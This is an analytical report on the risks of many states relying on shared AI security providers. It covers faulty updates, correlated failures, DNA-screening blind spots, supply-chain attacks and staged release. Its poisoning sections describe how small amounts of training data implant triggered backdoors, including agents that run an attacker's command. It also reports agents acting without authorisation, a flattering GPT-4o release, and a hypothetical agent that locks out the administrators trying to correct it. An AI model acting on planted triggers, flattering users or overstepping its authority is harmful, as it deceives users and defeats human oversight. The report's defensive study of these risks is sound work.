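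A small change can also alter many decisions. A new detection rule affects only the activity that matches it, but retraining a model to recognise one malicious program shifts weights that the model also uses to classify everything else. Even a change to a model's written instructions can have wide effects. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction for its programming assistant, Claude Code, to keep its answers short. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation for two models, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company withdrew the instruction after four days.

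When a defensive model wrongly classifies an attack as harmless, it returns a normal result. The machines keep running with no error on the screen, and the customer learns of the mistake only if something else reveals the intruder.

### Missed attacks, false alarms and wrongful actions

Suppose that after an update, the model that all twenty states share can no longer detect one class of attack. An attacker who obtains the product can test attacks on it in private until one works, then use that attack against every state.

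An update can also make the model block too many legitimate connections. Say a hospital's network makes a million legitimate connections a day and the model blocks one of them by mistake. After the update, it blocks one in ten thousand. It still allows 99.99 percent of legitimate connections, but the hospital now loses a hundred a day, and some of those carry test results or prescriptions. Staff would quickly notice and complain, as visitors did when Cloudflare's feature file failed.

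The damage can be worse if the model is an agent, a system that carries out a series of actions on its own. It may have authority to disconnect machines, lock accounts or delete files. Suppose it wrongly flags an administrator's account as stolen. It locks the account, treats the administrator's attempts to get back in as further proof, and then locks the accounts of colleagues who try to help, shutting out the people who could correct the error. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under test had acted on outside organisations' systems without authorisation.

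No publicly known incident has disabled several states through a defensive AI model. The closest evidence comes from DNA screening, experiments with poisoned training data, and faulty releases of general-purpose models.

### What a good test score can hide

Suppose the provider tests each new version on 1,000 attacks, drawn at random from a large collection in which one class makes up 1 in 1,000. An update makes the model miss that class completely. The chance that the test contains none of it is

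0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so in 37 percent of such tests the new fault cannot affect the score at all.

In another 37 percent of cases, the test contains exactly one attack of that class, which hardly helps. A model that catches 98 percent of other attacks still misses about twenty of them, and that number commonly varies by four or five by chance, so one more miss looks like ordinary variation. Tripling the test to 3,000 attacks cuts the chance of containing none of the class to 5 percent, but the provider would still typically see only about three extra misses on top of about sixty others.

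Sorting the attacks by class works much better. If the provider tests fifty attacks of each class, and the old version caught 49 in one class while the new version catches none, the drop will be obvious. The twenty states could also find the failure by pooling their results. If each state tested 1,000 random attacks, it would see about one extra miss. Sorted by class, the pooled results would show about twenty misses out of about twenty attacks in the affected class. Both methods require examples of the class and someone who has recognised it as a class.

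An attack class's share of the test also doesn't indicate its share of a real campaign. Once attackers know which class gets through, they can use it exclusively, and a model that scores 97.9 percent on the test could then stop none of their attacks.

### DNA screening tools that shared a weakness

The best-documented blind spot in a shared defence is in DNA screening. *Beyond sequence similarity* explains that this screening usually depends on how closely an order resembles known dangerous sequences. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann asked whether AI protein-design tools could rewrite a toxin so that it kept its shape but no longer resembled the original sequence. They generated thousands of versions of the poison ricin on a computer. Two large DNA makers helped them test the screening, and the rewritten sequences passed undetected,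 according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*.

Horvitz, Wittmann and a larger team then published a wider study in the journal Science, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). They used three openly available design models to produce 76,080 sequences based on 72 proteins of concern, and sent them to four developers of screening software. *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), an article from AIChE, a society of chemical engineers, reports that the screening tools failed to flag hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences. Microsoft's summary of the Science paper refers to thousands of variants, perhaps because it includes those that would probably not work.

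Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the same tools had flagged nearly all the proteins in their original forms. The tools would therefore have scored excellently in a test on known toxins.

The study is limited evidence about dangerous updates. Nobody made the toxins, and the team relied on software to predict which sequences would fold into the right shape. The weakness also didn't come from an update. It had always been there and became important when protein design improved, so a state could acquire a new blind spot without installing anything.

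The repair took much longer than those at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. The team worked discreetly for ten months before a patch went out to DNA makers around the world, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. After patching, about 3 percent of the potentially dangerous sequences still got through. Horvitz imagined that such patches might one day arrive in the background, like a Windows update. That would help states close a shared gap quickly, but one faulty patch could also reach all of them directly. States would have trouble checking the patches, because the most sensitive data, including the redesigned sequences, is available only to researchers who apply to a neutral body.

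A follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the four patched tools could still recognise the redesigned genes from short pieces. It used 5,505 sequences of concern and 1,036 harmless ones for comparison. Two tools did about as well on most pieces as on whole genes. A third missed more dangerous sequences as the pieces got shorter, and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones. Newer versions of both weaker tools did better. The study didn't include the unpatched versions, so it can't show whether the patch caused the fourth tool's false alarms.

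Wittmann and colleagues conclude that patched tools are effective against the design models in wide use, but they expect this kind of screening to weaken as the models improve. They rely partly on a separate laboratory study of harmless proteins, which suggested that current models may struggle to make a protein that both works and avoids the patched tools. Their test somewhat favoured the tools because it mainly used redesigned sequences that at least three of the four tools had caught when whole. Several of the researchers work for companies that make screening software or sell DNA, which gave them access to the tools but also an interest in a good result.

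### Poisoned training data

Nobody intended the weakness in DNA screening, but an attacker could try to create a weakness deliberately by adding documents to a model's training text. The attacker would aim for a different kind of backdoor from the one in SolarWinds, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 documents in the training text were enough to implant a behaviour in models of every size tested, while 100 were not. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker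 must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be an enormous amount for a large model.

The implanted behaviour was crude, since the model just produced gibberish when the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues did not show that it would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a product, and they found that more training on clean text gradually weakened a similar backdoor. They also did not determine whether more complicated behaviour takes more documents to implant.

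In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then turned them into agents using only clean data. The poisoned text taught the models to run a command of the attacker's choice when they encountered a trigger. When the trigger was one that could occur naturally in the victim's own files, the largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of the test prompts. With a rare, artificial trigger, it did so on 10.5 percent.

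These rates count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked, so they overstate the chance for a single attempt. The poison also made up 0.1 percent of the training text, about 240 times as much text as the 250 documents contained, although the largest model still showed some effect at a two-hundredth of that share. Success rose with model size, but all three models were small, and it's uncertain how far the trend continues.

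The most worrying result for a buyer is that the poisoned models looked normal. On general tests after the first stage of training, the largest poisoned model averaged 58.5 percent, against 58.3 percent for a clean model. None of the poisoned agents produced the attacker's command in response to ordinary requests for commands. A bigger random test helped with the rare class of attack, but it wouldn't have helped here, because an ordinary test might not contain the trigger at all.

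Neither experiment involved a security product. A poisoned defensive model might fail to flag any program that carries the attacker's mark, in all twenty states at once, but nobody has shown how much poisoned data that would take or whether the effect would survive the provider's own training. Code signing would not detect the poisoning, and neither would having outsiders rebuild the update.

Researchers have started to build scanners for such backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as one in five. The scanner also looks mainly for fixed triggers and may miss ones that vary with context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*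 (2026) describes another method, which found phrases similar to the trigger in two backdoored models without ever setting off the hidden behaviour. Such phrases could help an inspector decide where to look, but they would not prove that the model is dangerous.

### Faulty releases that passed their tests

Developers have also released faulty versions of general-purpose models by accident. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in a way that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

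OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' ratings. Its automated tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. Engineers changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday they began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

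The provider could therefore return to a last known good version, but not instantly, even on its own computers. Users' approval was a poor guide to whether the update was sound, because users tend to like this kind of fault. A ministry might similarly be pleased with a security update that produced fewer alarms, before finding out that the update was missing real threats.

Other faults take longer to find. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three errors in the systems that run its Claude models. The first began on 5 August 2025 and sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which gave worse answers. It affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests at first. After a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, that rose to 16 percent in the worst hour on 31 August. Anthropic had a fix ready on 4 September, but it didn't reach every cloud platform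 until 18 September.

The errors affected some users much more than others, because a user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to be sent back there with the next one. Among customers using the same model through Amazon's cloud, at most 0.18 percent of requests went to a wrong server, and through Google's, less than 0.0004 percent did. If the twenty states used a shared model through different hosts, a hosting error might not affect them all equally, but a fault in the model itself would still affect them all.

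Anthropic had tested the changes and tried them on small groups, but its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited how much of users' conversations engineers could see. Limited visibility would be a bigger problem with states. India's response team already keeps sensitive data away from Mythos, and a provider that can't see a government's traffic will find it harder to find out why its model got worse.

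On 26 March 2026 Anthropic released a change to Claude Code that should have cleared old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session. Because of a programming error, it cleared the reasoning at every step afterwards, so the assistant kept working but forgot why it had chosen its actions. The error passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by the company's own staff. An unrelated experiment hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. Engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause. When Anthropic later had a newer model and its predecessor review the faulty code along with the surrounding code, only the newer model found the error.

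Most of these faults lay in the software or instructions around the model, so a provider of defensive AI would have to test those as carefully as the model's weights. In all three episodes, users' complaints helped expose the problem. A hospital can report an update that blocks its prescriptions but not an intruder it hasn't noticed, so a missed attack could last longer than the month Anthropic took to correct its first error.

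### What tests and limits on authority can catch

A strong provider can guard against some of these failures. It can test every new version on a collection of attacks kept out of the training data, so that the model can't have memorised them. It can also pay specialists to invent attacks. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Khan and Thorat, 2026) calls for this kind of adversarial testing in DNA screening, where lists of known dangers change too slowly. The Microsoft project is a strong example in favour of such testing, because the researchers found the weakness by looking for it before anyone was known to have exploited it.

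Held-out attacks become less useful as a test each time engineers use them. If a version fails and the engineers adjust it until it passes, they have partly fitted the model to those attacks. The provider therefore needs a steady supply of new attacks, and even those won't cover a type of attack that nobody has imagined.

The provider can also run the new version beside the old one on live traffic and compare the results. If the old version flags an attack and the new one doesn't, an analyst can investigate, but this requires staff. If the versions differed on only one event in ten thousand, a ministry whose network produces ten million events a day would have a thousand disagreements to examine each day.

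The trial also needs an attack of the right class to arrive while it is running. If such attacks hit the twenty states about once a month in total, a one-day trial has about a 3 percent chance of including one, and a thirty-day trial about 63 percent. Keeping the old version running after the switch would extend the comparison, but it would require more computing and produce more disagreements to read. Comparing versions also reveals only what has changed, so it would miss a weakness that two successive versions of a DNA screening tool shared, and both would have cleared the redesigned toxins.

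States can limit what an agent may do without a person's approval. If an agent may disconnect no more than 2 percent of a hospital's machines an hour without approval, a bad update could cut off at most 20 of 1,000 machines in the first hour instead of all of them. Separate software that the provider's updates can't change has to enforce the limit, or the bad update might remove it.

Such a limit also slows the response to a real attack. NotPetya crossed Maersk's worldwide network in seven minutes, too quickly for an agent that must stop after 20 machines and wait for a person. A state could set stricter limits on actions that are harder to undo. The agent might be allowed to cut a connection between two offices immediately, with the cut expiring after an hour unless someone extends it, but need approval to delete files or lock out administrators. Hospitals would need stricter limits than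 ordinary offices, because an hour without a connection can do lasting harm there.

Limits on a model's authority don't help when it misses an attack, because it takes no action for them to restrict. A state could instead run daily drills, sending harmless imitations of known attacks through its defence and checking that they trigger an alarm. Anthropic made a related promise after its 2025 errors, to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. Drills would reveal within a day that an update had removed protection against a known attack, but they would miss a class of attack that nobody has thought to imitate, or a trigger known only to the attacker. For those, the states would have to notice the intruder by some other means, as FireEye did with the SolarWinds backdoor.

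## Whether a second provider would fail independently

If a state's defence misses an attack, another company's product might still catch it, provided the two products don't share a blind spot. The figure of one in ten billion for five providers all failing in a year also assumes that companies fail independently. Researchers tested this assumption on ordinary programs in the 1980s and, more recently, on AI models and the programs they write. Separately made systems failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

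### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program, running all the versions together and accepting the majority's answer. This method, called N-version programming, works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program passed 200 random tests and was then run on a million more.

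The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs written at different universities also failed on the same tests. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from California failed on all of those tests. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

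About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two ways this can happen. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They did not blame the specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier experiment revealed ambiguities in it.

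The experiment covered a single task and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. But the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted, and left open whether it was still worth using. Some supporters of the method attacked the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

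Shared difficulty can cause shared failures even if nobody copies anybody. Say that nine attacks in ten are easy and each of two providers misses 1 percent of them, while the rest are hard and each provider misses half. Each then misses 5.9 percent of all attacks. Multiplying 5.9 percent by itself suggests that both miss the same attack 0.35 percent of the time, but the true figure is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or about 2.5 percent. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a general formula for an AI model that writes code and another that checks it. For two defences it becomes

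P(both miss) = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

Here a and b are the chances that each provider misses a particular attack, and E is the average over all attacks. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two providers tend to miss the same attacks. Multiplying the two averages gives the correct chance that both providers miss an attack only if the covariance is zero.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

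In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the missile specification to AI coding agents. They made 69 attempts using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of these produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. On a million further tests, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. That excess is smaller than the one in 1986, though both depend heavily on the worst program in each set.

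Programs often failed on the same tests even when they came from different companies' agents or were written in different languages. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these pairs both programs failed on exactly the same tests. In 87 of those 121 pairs, the two programs came from different agent systems. The most common mistake concerned whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The answer depends on the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

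Ron and colleagues then formed every group of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68 percent of the groups never failed. The published totals imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 tests. These shared failures account for about 157 of the single-program average, and voting reduced them only to 131 because nearly a third of the groups contained at least two programs with the mistake. Voting removed almost all of the other 230 failures, most of which came from one very bad program. If defensive products behave similarly, adding a second and third provider would protect the states well against a mistake that only one company makes, but poorly against one that much of the industry makes.

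### How alike the models' errors are

A defensive model judges activity directly, so its own errors matter more than errors in code it might write. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a public leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

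Choosing models from different companies reduced the agreement only slightly. On the smaller leaderboard, after Kim and colleagues allowed for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy had a larger effect, with predicted agreement rising by about 13 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. States would want the most accurate products, which may also make the most similar errors.

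Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for how often two models would agree by chance, given their accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those by other developers in its band. More accurate models made more similar errors. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty did not seem to explain the trend.

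Their measure, κ, is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that behave identically. For two products that each miss a share m of attacks, it reduces to

P(both miss) = m² + κm(1 − m)

If each product misses 2 percent of attacks and κ is 0, both miss the same attack 0.04 percent of the time. If κ is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, both miss it about 1 percent of the time, or 25 times as often. The second product would then catch only about half of what the first one missed, instead of 98 percent.

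Both studies used general knowledge and reasoning tests, and Kim and colleagues also used judgements of job applicants. Some shared "errors" may come from questions whose official answer is wrong, since accurate models would tend to give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

No published study appears to have measured whether defensive models from different providers miss the same attacks. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine AI models, at least 62 percent of which contained a vulnerability. The models made broadly the same coding errors, but the analysis tested how they write code, not how they detect attacks. The DNA screening study is more relevant because tools from four developers shared a weakness in detecting redesigned toxins. However, such tools mostly compare orders with known sequences, so the result is weak evidence of how often two AI models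 would miss the same intruder.

### Dependencies that providers share

Providers can also fail together because they rely on the same supplier. A standard for checking software, IEEE 1012, defines independence as technical, managerial and financial separation from the developer. As Ghanem points out, two organisations can meet all three conditions and still use the same AI model. Several kinds of shared dependency could affect the five providers:

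- Underlying models. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that more than 80 percent of deployments depend on three model providers. If five security companies all built their products on models from those three, at least two would share a supplier. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from such a supplier's failure for now, so states might find it hard to insure against one.
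- Cloud hosts and networks. Competing models can run in the same data centres, or customers can reach them through the same company's network. The Cloudflare outage affected OpenAI and Anthropic on the same day.
- Chips. A defect in a widely used AI chip, or in the software that controls it, could stop several hosted models or corrupt their answers.
- Training data. Developers collect much of the same public text and code. The 250 documents that were enough to poison the models tested by Souly and colleagues could enter several companies' collections from one website.
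- Open-source libraries. Companies build their products from free components that outsiders maintain, and a malicious version of one component can reach all of them.
- Jurisdiction. One government could give the same order to every provider under its authority.

Everyone would notice if a shared cloud host stopped working, but a gap in shared training data could leave five products unable to detect the same attack for years. Requiring separate data centres would not protect a state against that gap.

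### One library that reached two AI companies

In May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). TanStack is a free collection of tools for building user interfaces, with more than 177 million downloads a week. The Hacker News (2026) quotes TanStack's explanation that the attackers tampered with stored files its automated build system trusted. This let them capture the token the system used to publish new versions, so they didn't need a maintainer's password. The victims included two AI developers, OpenAI and the French company Mistral.

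OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware reached two employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. Those repositories also held certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps. The company found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its production systems or intellectual property, altered its software or signed malicious programs with its certificates. It replaced the certificates as a precaution and gave Mac users until 12 June to update their apps. OpenAI had been introducing controls that would have prevented the download, but the two devices did not have them yet. The Hacker News adds that OpenAI had already replaced its Mac certificates in April, after attackers compromised a different library.

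Mistral (2026) traced its part of the incident to one developer's device and reported no effect on its infrastructure. But the attack led to malicious versions of the packages that customers use to connect their programs to Mistral's models, and these stayed online for about three hours. The JavaScript versions didn't work because they pointed to a missing file. The Python version stole credentials from Linux machines. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that Mistral also confirmed that a code management system was compromised. The company said its core code, hosted services, managed user data, and research and testing environments were not affected. The attackers claimed to have about 5 gigabytes of its internal source code and offered it for $25,000.

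One library gave the same attackers a way into an American and a French developer within days. If the states had chosen providers from two countries, this attack could still have reached both. But neither company reported losing service, so the attack does not appear to have caused the kind of failure that would disable the twenty states. Most of what is known about the damage comes from the companies themselves.

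The attackers mainly wanted credentials, but their malware could also destroy data. According to The Hacker News, it had a one-in-six chance of deleting every file it could reach on machines that seemed to be in Israel or Iran. Attackers could therefore target particular countries through a shared component, whichever provider they used.

The same group also claimed a theft that month from GitHub, where many software companies keep their code. GitHub confirmed the loss of at least 3,800 internal repositories but saw no sign that customers' data was affected, according to CPO Magazine's *GitHub Hacker Claims Security Breach Involved About 4,000 Internal Repositories*. If attackers had been able to change customers' code there, they could have reached many providers through one host.

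### How a common cause changes the odds

In the earlier example, five providers serve four states each, and each provider has a 1 percent chance per year of disabling its customers. Now let a tenth of that risk come from a common cause that disables all five together. The common cause has a 0.1 percent chance of occurring in a year, and each provider has a further chance of about 0.9 percent of failing alone. If p is a provider's total risk, β is the fraction due to the common cause and n is the number of providers, then

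P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

With five providers this is 0.001 + 0.009⁵. The second term is less than one in ten billion, so the chance that all twenty states lose their defence is almost exactly 1 in 1,000. That is a tenth of the chance with one provider, but far higher than if the five failed independently. The chance would be about 1 in 10,000 if β were 1 percent, and about 1 in 200 if β were a half.

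Most of this improvement comes from adding the second provider. With two providers, the chance of total failure is about 1 in 925, and three more only lower it to 1 in 1,000. The extra providers also limit the damage when one fails alone, because each serves fewer states. But no number of providers can bring the chance of total failure below βp. To lower it further, the states would have to make the providers less alike, for example by requiring different cloud hosts and different underlying models.

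In the example with the repair crews, the expected loss with five providers rises from 0.07 to 0.2 state-days a year when β is a tenth. The common cause accounts for 0.14 of the 0.2. A single provider would lose 1.4, so dividing the states among five equally reliable companies still prevents most of the loss. If the five are less reliable than the single provider, each with a 3 percent yearly chance of failing, their advantage disappears once β reaches about 30 percent.

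### Estimating the common fraction

The value of one tenth used above for β is an assumption, and the states couldn't learn the real value by waiting for failures. Five providers with these risks would have about one failure between them every twenty years, and the common cause would occur once in a thousand years on average. Butler and Finelli similarly argue, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments can't justify assuming independence in such software when the required failure rates are extremely low.

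States could learn more from smaller and more frequent events. Each provider could disclose its cloud hosts, main software libraries, underlying models and arrangements for storing signing keys. States could then combine the failure records of the items that providers share with exercises that switch one off to see which defences stop working. They could also learn from near misses such as the TanStack attack, if the companies disclosed how far the attackers got and which barrier stopped them.

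Shared blind spots are easier to measure. An inspection body could run the same 10,000 new attacks against two products and record which attacks each one missed. If each product missed 2 percent and the misses were independent, both would miss the same four attacks on average. If both missed the same 100, they would be failing together 25 times as often as independent products. Ghanem proposes a similar "coincident-failure ratio" for models that write and check code. The inspectors would have to calculate the ratio separately for each class of attack, because two products might miss the same old viruses but different new ones.

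A high ratio in that test would not give the value of β for outages. Two products could miss the same attacks while running in separate data centres, or miss different attacks while relying on one cloud host. The states would need separate estimates for missed attacks, outages and compromised updates.

### Two providers in the same state

A group of states can split between two providers, or every state can install both. In the earlier calculation for a single state, a second product made losing protection less likely but crashes more likely, because a bad update from either company could crash the machines. The table extends that calculation to all twenty states. Under its assumptions, each provider has a 1 percent yearly chance of sending an update that removes protection and a separate 1 percent yearly chance of sending one that crashes its customers' machines. A tenth of each risk comes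 from a cause shared by both providers.

| Arrangement | All twenty states lose protection | Machines crash in all twenty states |
|---|---|---|
| One provider for all | 1% | 1% |
| Two providers, ten states each | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Both providers in every state | 0.11% | 1.9% |

If all twenty states install both products, an attacker needs to take over only one of the two update channels to send a destructive program to all of them.

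A state that installs both products can also notice when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red if their results differed. A hospital has no equivalent safe response, because disconnecting a machine may interrupt a patient's care and leaving it connected may let an intruder in, so someone has to decide quickly which product is right.

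A state running two products could decide in advance what to do when they disagree. If it blocks whatever either product flags, it misses an attack only when both products miss it, but it gets the false alarms of both. If it blocks only what both flag, it gets fewer false alarms, but if each product independently misses 2 percent of attacks, almost 4 percent get through. States with different providers could also compare results, though exchanging reports between governments would probably take longer than comparing results inside one network.

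Agreement between two similar models is weak evidence that an update is safe. Goel and colleagues found that AI models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. If a state asked one provider's model to review another's updates, the review could miss weaknesses the two models share. Ghanem argues that, for the kinds of fault they cover, fixed-rule analysers and mathematical proofs don't share a learned model's blind spots. A different kind of check might therefore add more protection than a second AI model, at least against those faults.

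The state could also limit the second product by running it on separate machines that receive copies of network traffic and can raise alarms but not block anything. A bad update would then crash only the monitoring machines, and an intruder in that update channel would find it harder to reach the hospital's computers. The product would still see sensitive traffic, and someone would have to act on its alarms, which took ten days in the AOMEI case.

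## Whether staged release contains a bad update in time

Raghavan and Schneier thought staged release would have kept the CrowdStrike outage small. For the twenty states, it works only if the fault shows up in the first group to receive an update and no attacker strikes the other states while they wait.

### Rings, waiting times and the way back

A provider that stages its releases divides its customers' machines into rings. In 2020 Microsoft used five rings for Azure AD, the service that checks who is signing in to its cloud products. Over several days, changes went to a validation ring with no customer data, then to Microsoft's own staff, and then to customers, according to TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week*.

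After each ring, the provider waits and watches health signals such as crashes, error rates, memory use and the number of alarms. If a signal passes a preset limit, the release stops automatically and the machines return to the last known good version. A machine that crashes during startup can't send a crash report, so the provider also has to count machines that have stopped reporting. That count is hard to interpret at night, when people switch off healthy machines too.

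Staged release contains a bad update only if the wait between stages is longer than the time it takes to notice the fault. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, and 8.5 million machines crashed. If it had sent the file to 1 percent of machines for the first hour and then to 10 percent, and had still taken 78 minutes to withdraw it, roughly 850,000 machines would have crashed. If an automatic stop had halted the release within the first hour, about 85,000 would have crashed.

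After the outage, CrowdStrike adopted staged release for its detection rules. Its August 2024 root cause analysis describes releasing an update to a small group first and then to larger groups, waiting after each stage and returning to the earlier version if problems appear. The company also gave customers more control over when and where they receive the rules, and added the missing check on the length of the input list.

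In June 2025 Microsoft described new terms for its partner programme for antivirus makers, which require them to test their plans for handling incidents and to release updates gradually, in rings, with monitoring. It also announced a private preview, for selected companies, of a Windows platform on which security products can run outside the kernel. The preview did not yet remove security products from the kernel in general. If a product running outside the kernel had a fault like CrowdStrike's, the machine would be unprotected for a while but could still receive the correction.

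The system that stages releases can also be faulty. On 28 September 2020 Microsoft released an Azure AD update meant only for the validation ring, but a defect in the release system sent it to every ring at once. Engineers detected the problem within five minutes, according to ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage*. The same defect had corrupted the records that the automatic rollback needed, so they had to reverse the update by hand. For most of the next three hours, about 17 percent of sign-ins in the Americas succeeded, compared with 81 percent in Europe, according to the Microsoft analysis reproduced in MSPoweruser's *Microsoft posts root cause analysis* (2020).

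A similar failure occurred in October 2025 at Azure Front Door, Microsoft's network for delivering web content. A software defect let a bad settings change past the checks that should have blocked it, according to The Federal's *Microsoft Azure cloud services restored after major outage; here's what happened*. Microsoft blocked all further changes and restored the last known good version. It did so slowly to avoid overloading servers as they returned, and the outage lasted about eight hours, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained*.

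A state that relies on the provider's rings is therefore trusting one more shared system, and an intruder who controls the update channel might bypass the rings. A state could enforce its own delay on its machines with software that the provider can't change. This works only for updates that the state installs, so it would not have helped Azure AD's customers, who had no update to install.

### Why waiting has become more dangerous

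Many security updates close holes that attackers can use, and AI tools now find such holes very quickly. Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to a count by the security firm Qualys cited in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (Reuters, in The Business Times, 2026).

Attackers have also become faster. In 2018 and 2019 they took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw, according to research by Google's Mandiant division cited in ChannelNews' *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Global Outage Exposes Software Security Weaknesses*. By 2025 they were exploiting flaws an average of about a week before a patch was available.

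Staged release can make machines that are still waiting for a patch easier to attack. Once the first ring has the patch, an attacker who obtains a copy can compare it with the old version to find the flaw it fixes, then exploit that flaw on machines in later rings.

However, attackers exploit few of the flaws that researchers disclose. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026 and knew of attacks on 1,363, or about 1.4 percent. The true share is probably higher, because some attacks go unnoticed. Still, a provider could release most patches slowly, in stages, and rush out only those for flaws under attack, if it could identify those flaws early enough.

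A temporary shield can also protect vulnerable systems while their owners test the permanent fix. ChannelNews reports that Cisco and OpenAI have launched a free tool that does this. If the twenty states used such a shield, it would itself be a defensive update that had to arrive quickly. But a rule that blocks one kind of traffic is usually easier to undo than a change to the kernel.

### Suspicions and findings in November 2026

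Between 12 and 16 November 2026, Microsoft's email service, US air traffic control and the largest American bank all had serious failures. Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, said companies' patching was sometimes causing short-term disruption. Singh reports in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* that Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, ruled out a cyberattack and blamed the pressure to fix flaws immediately, sometimes with several updates at once. Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of a company that tests defences by attacking them, told Reuters that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours and without full testing.

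These were suspicions about a general pattern. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, told a House committee that nothing so far indicated the outages were related. None of the organisations involved has blamed a rushed security patch.

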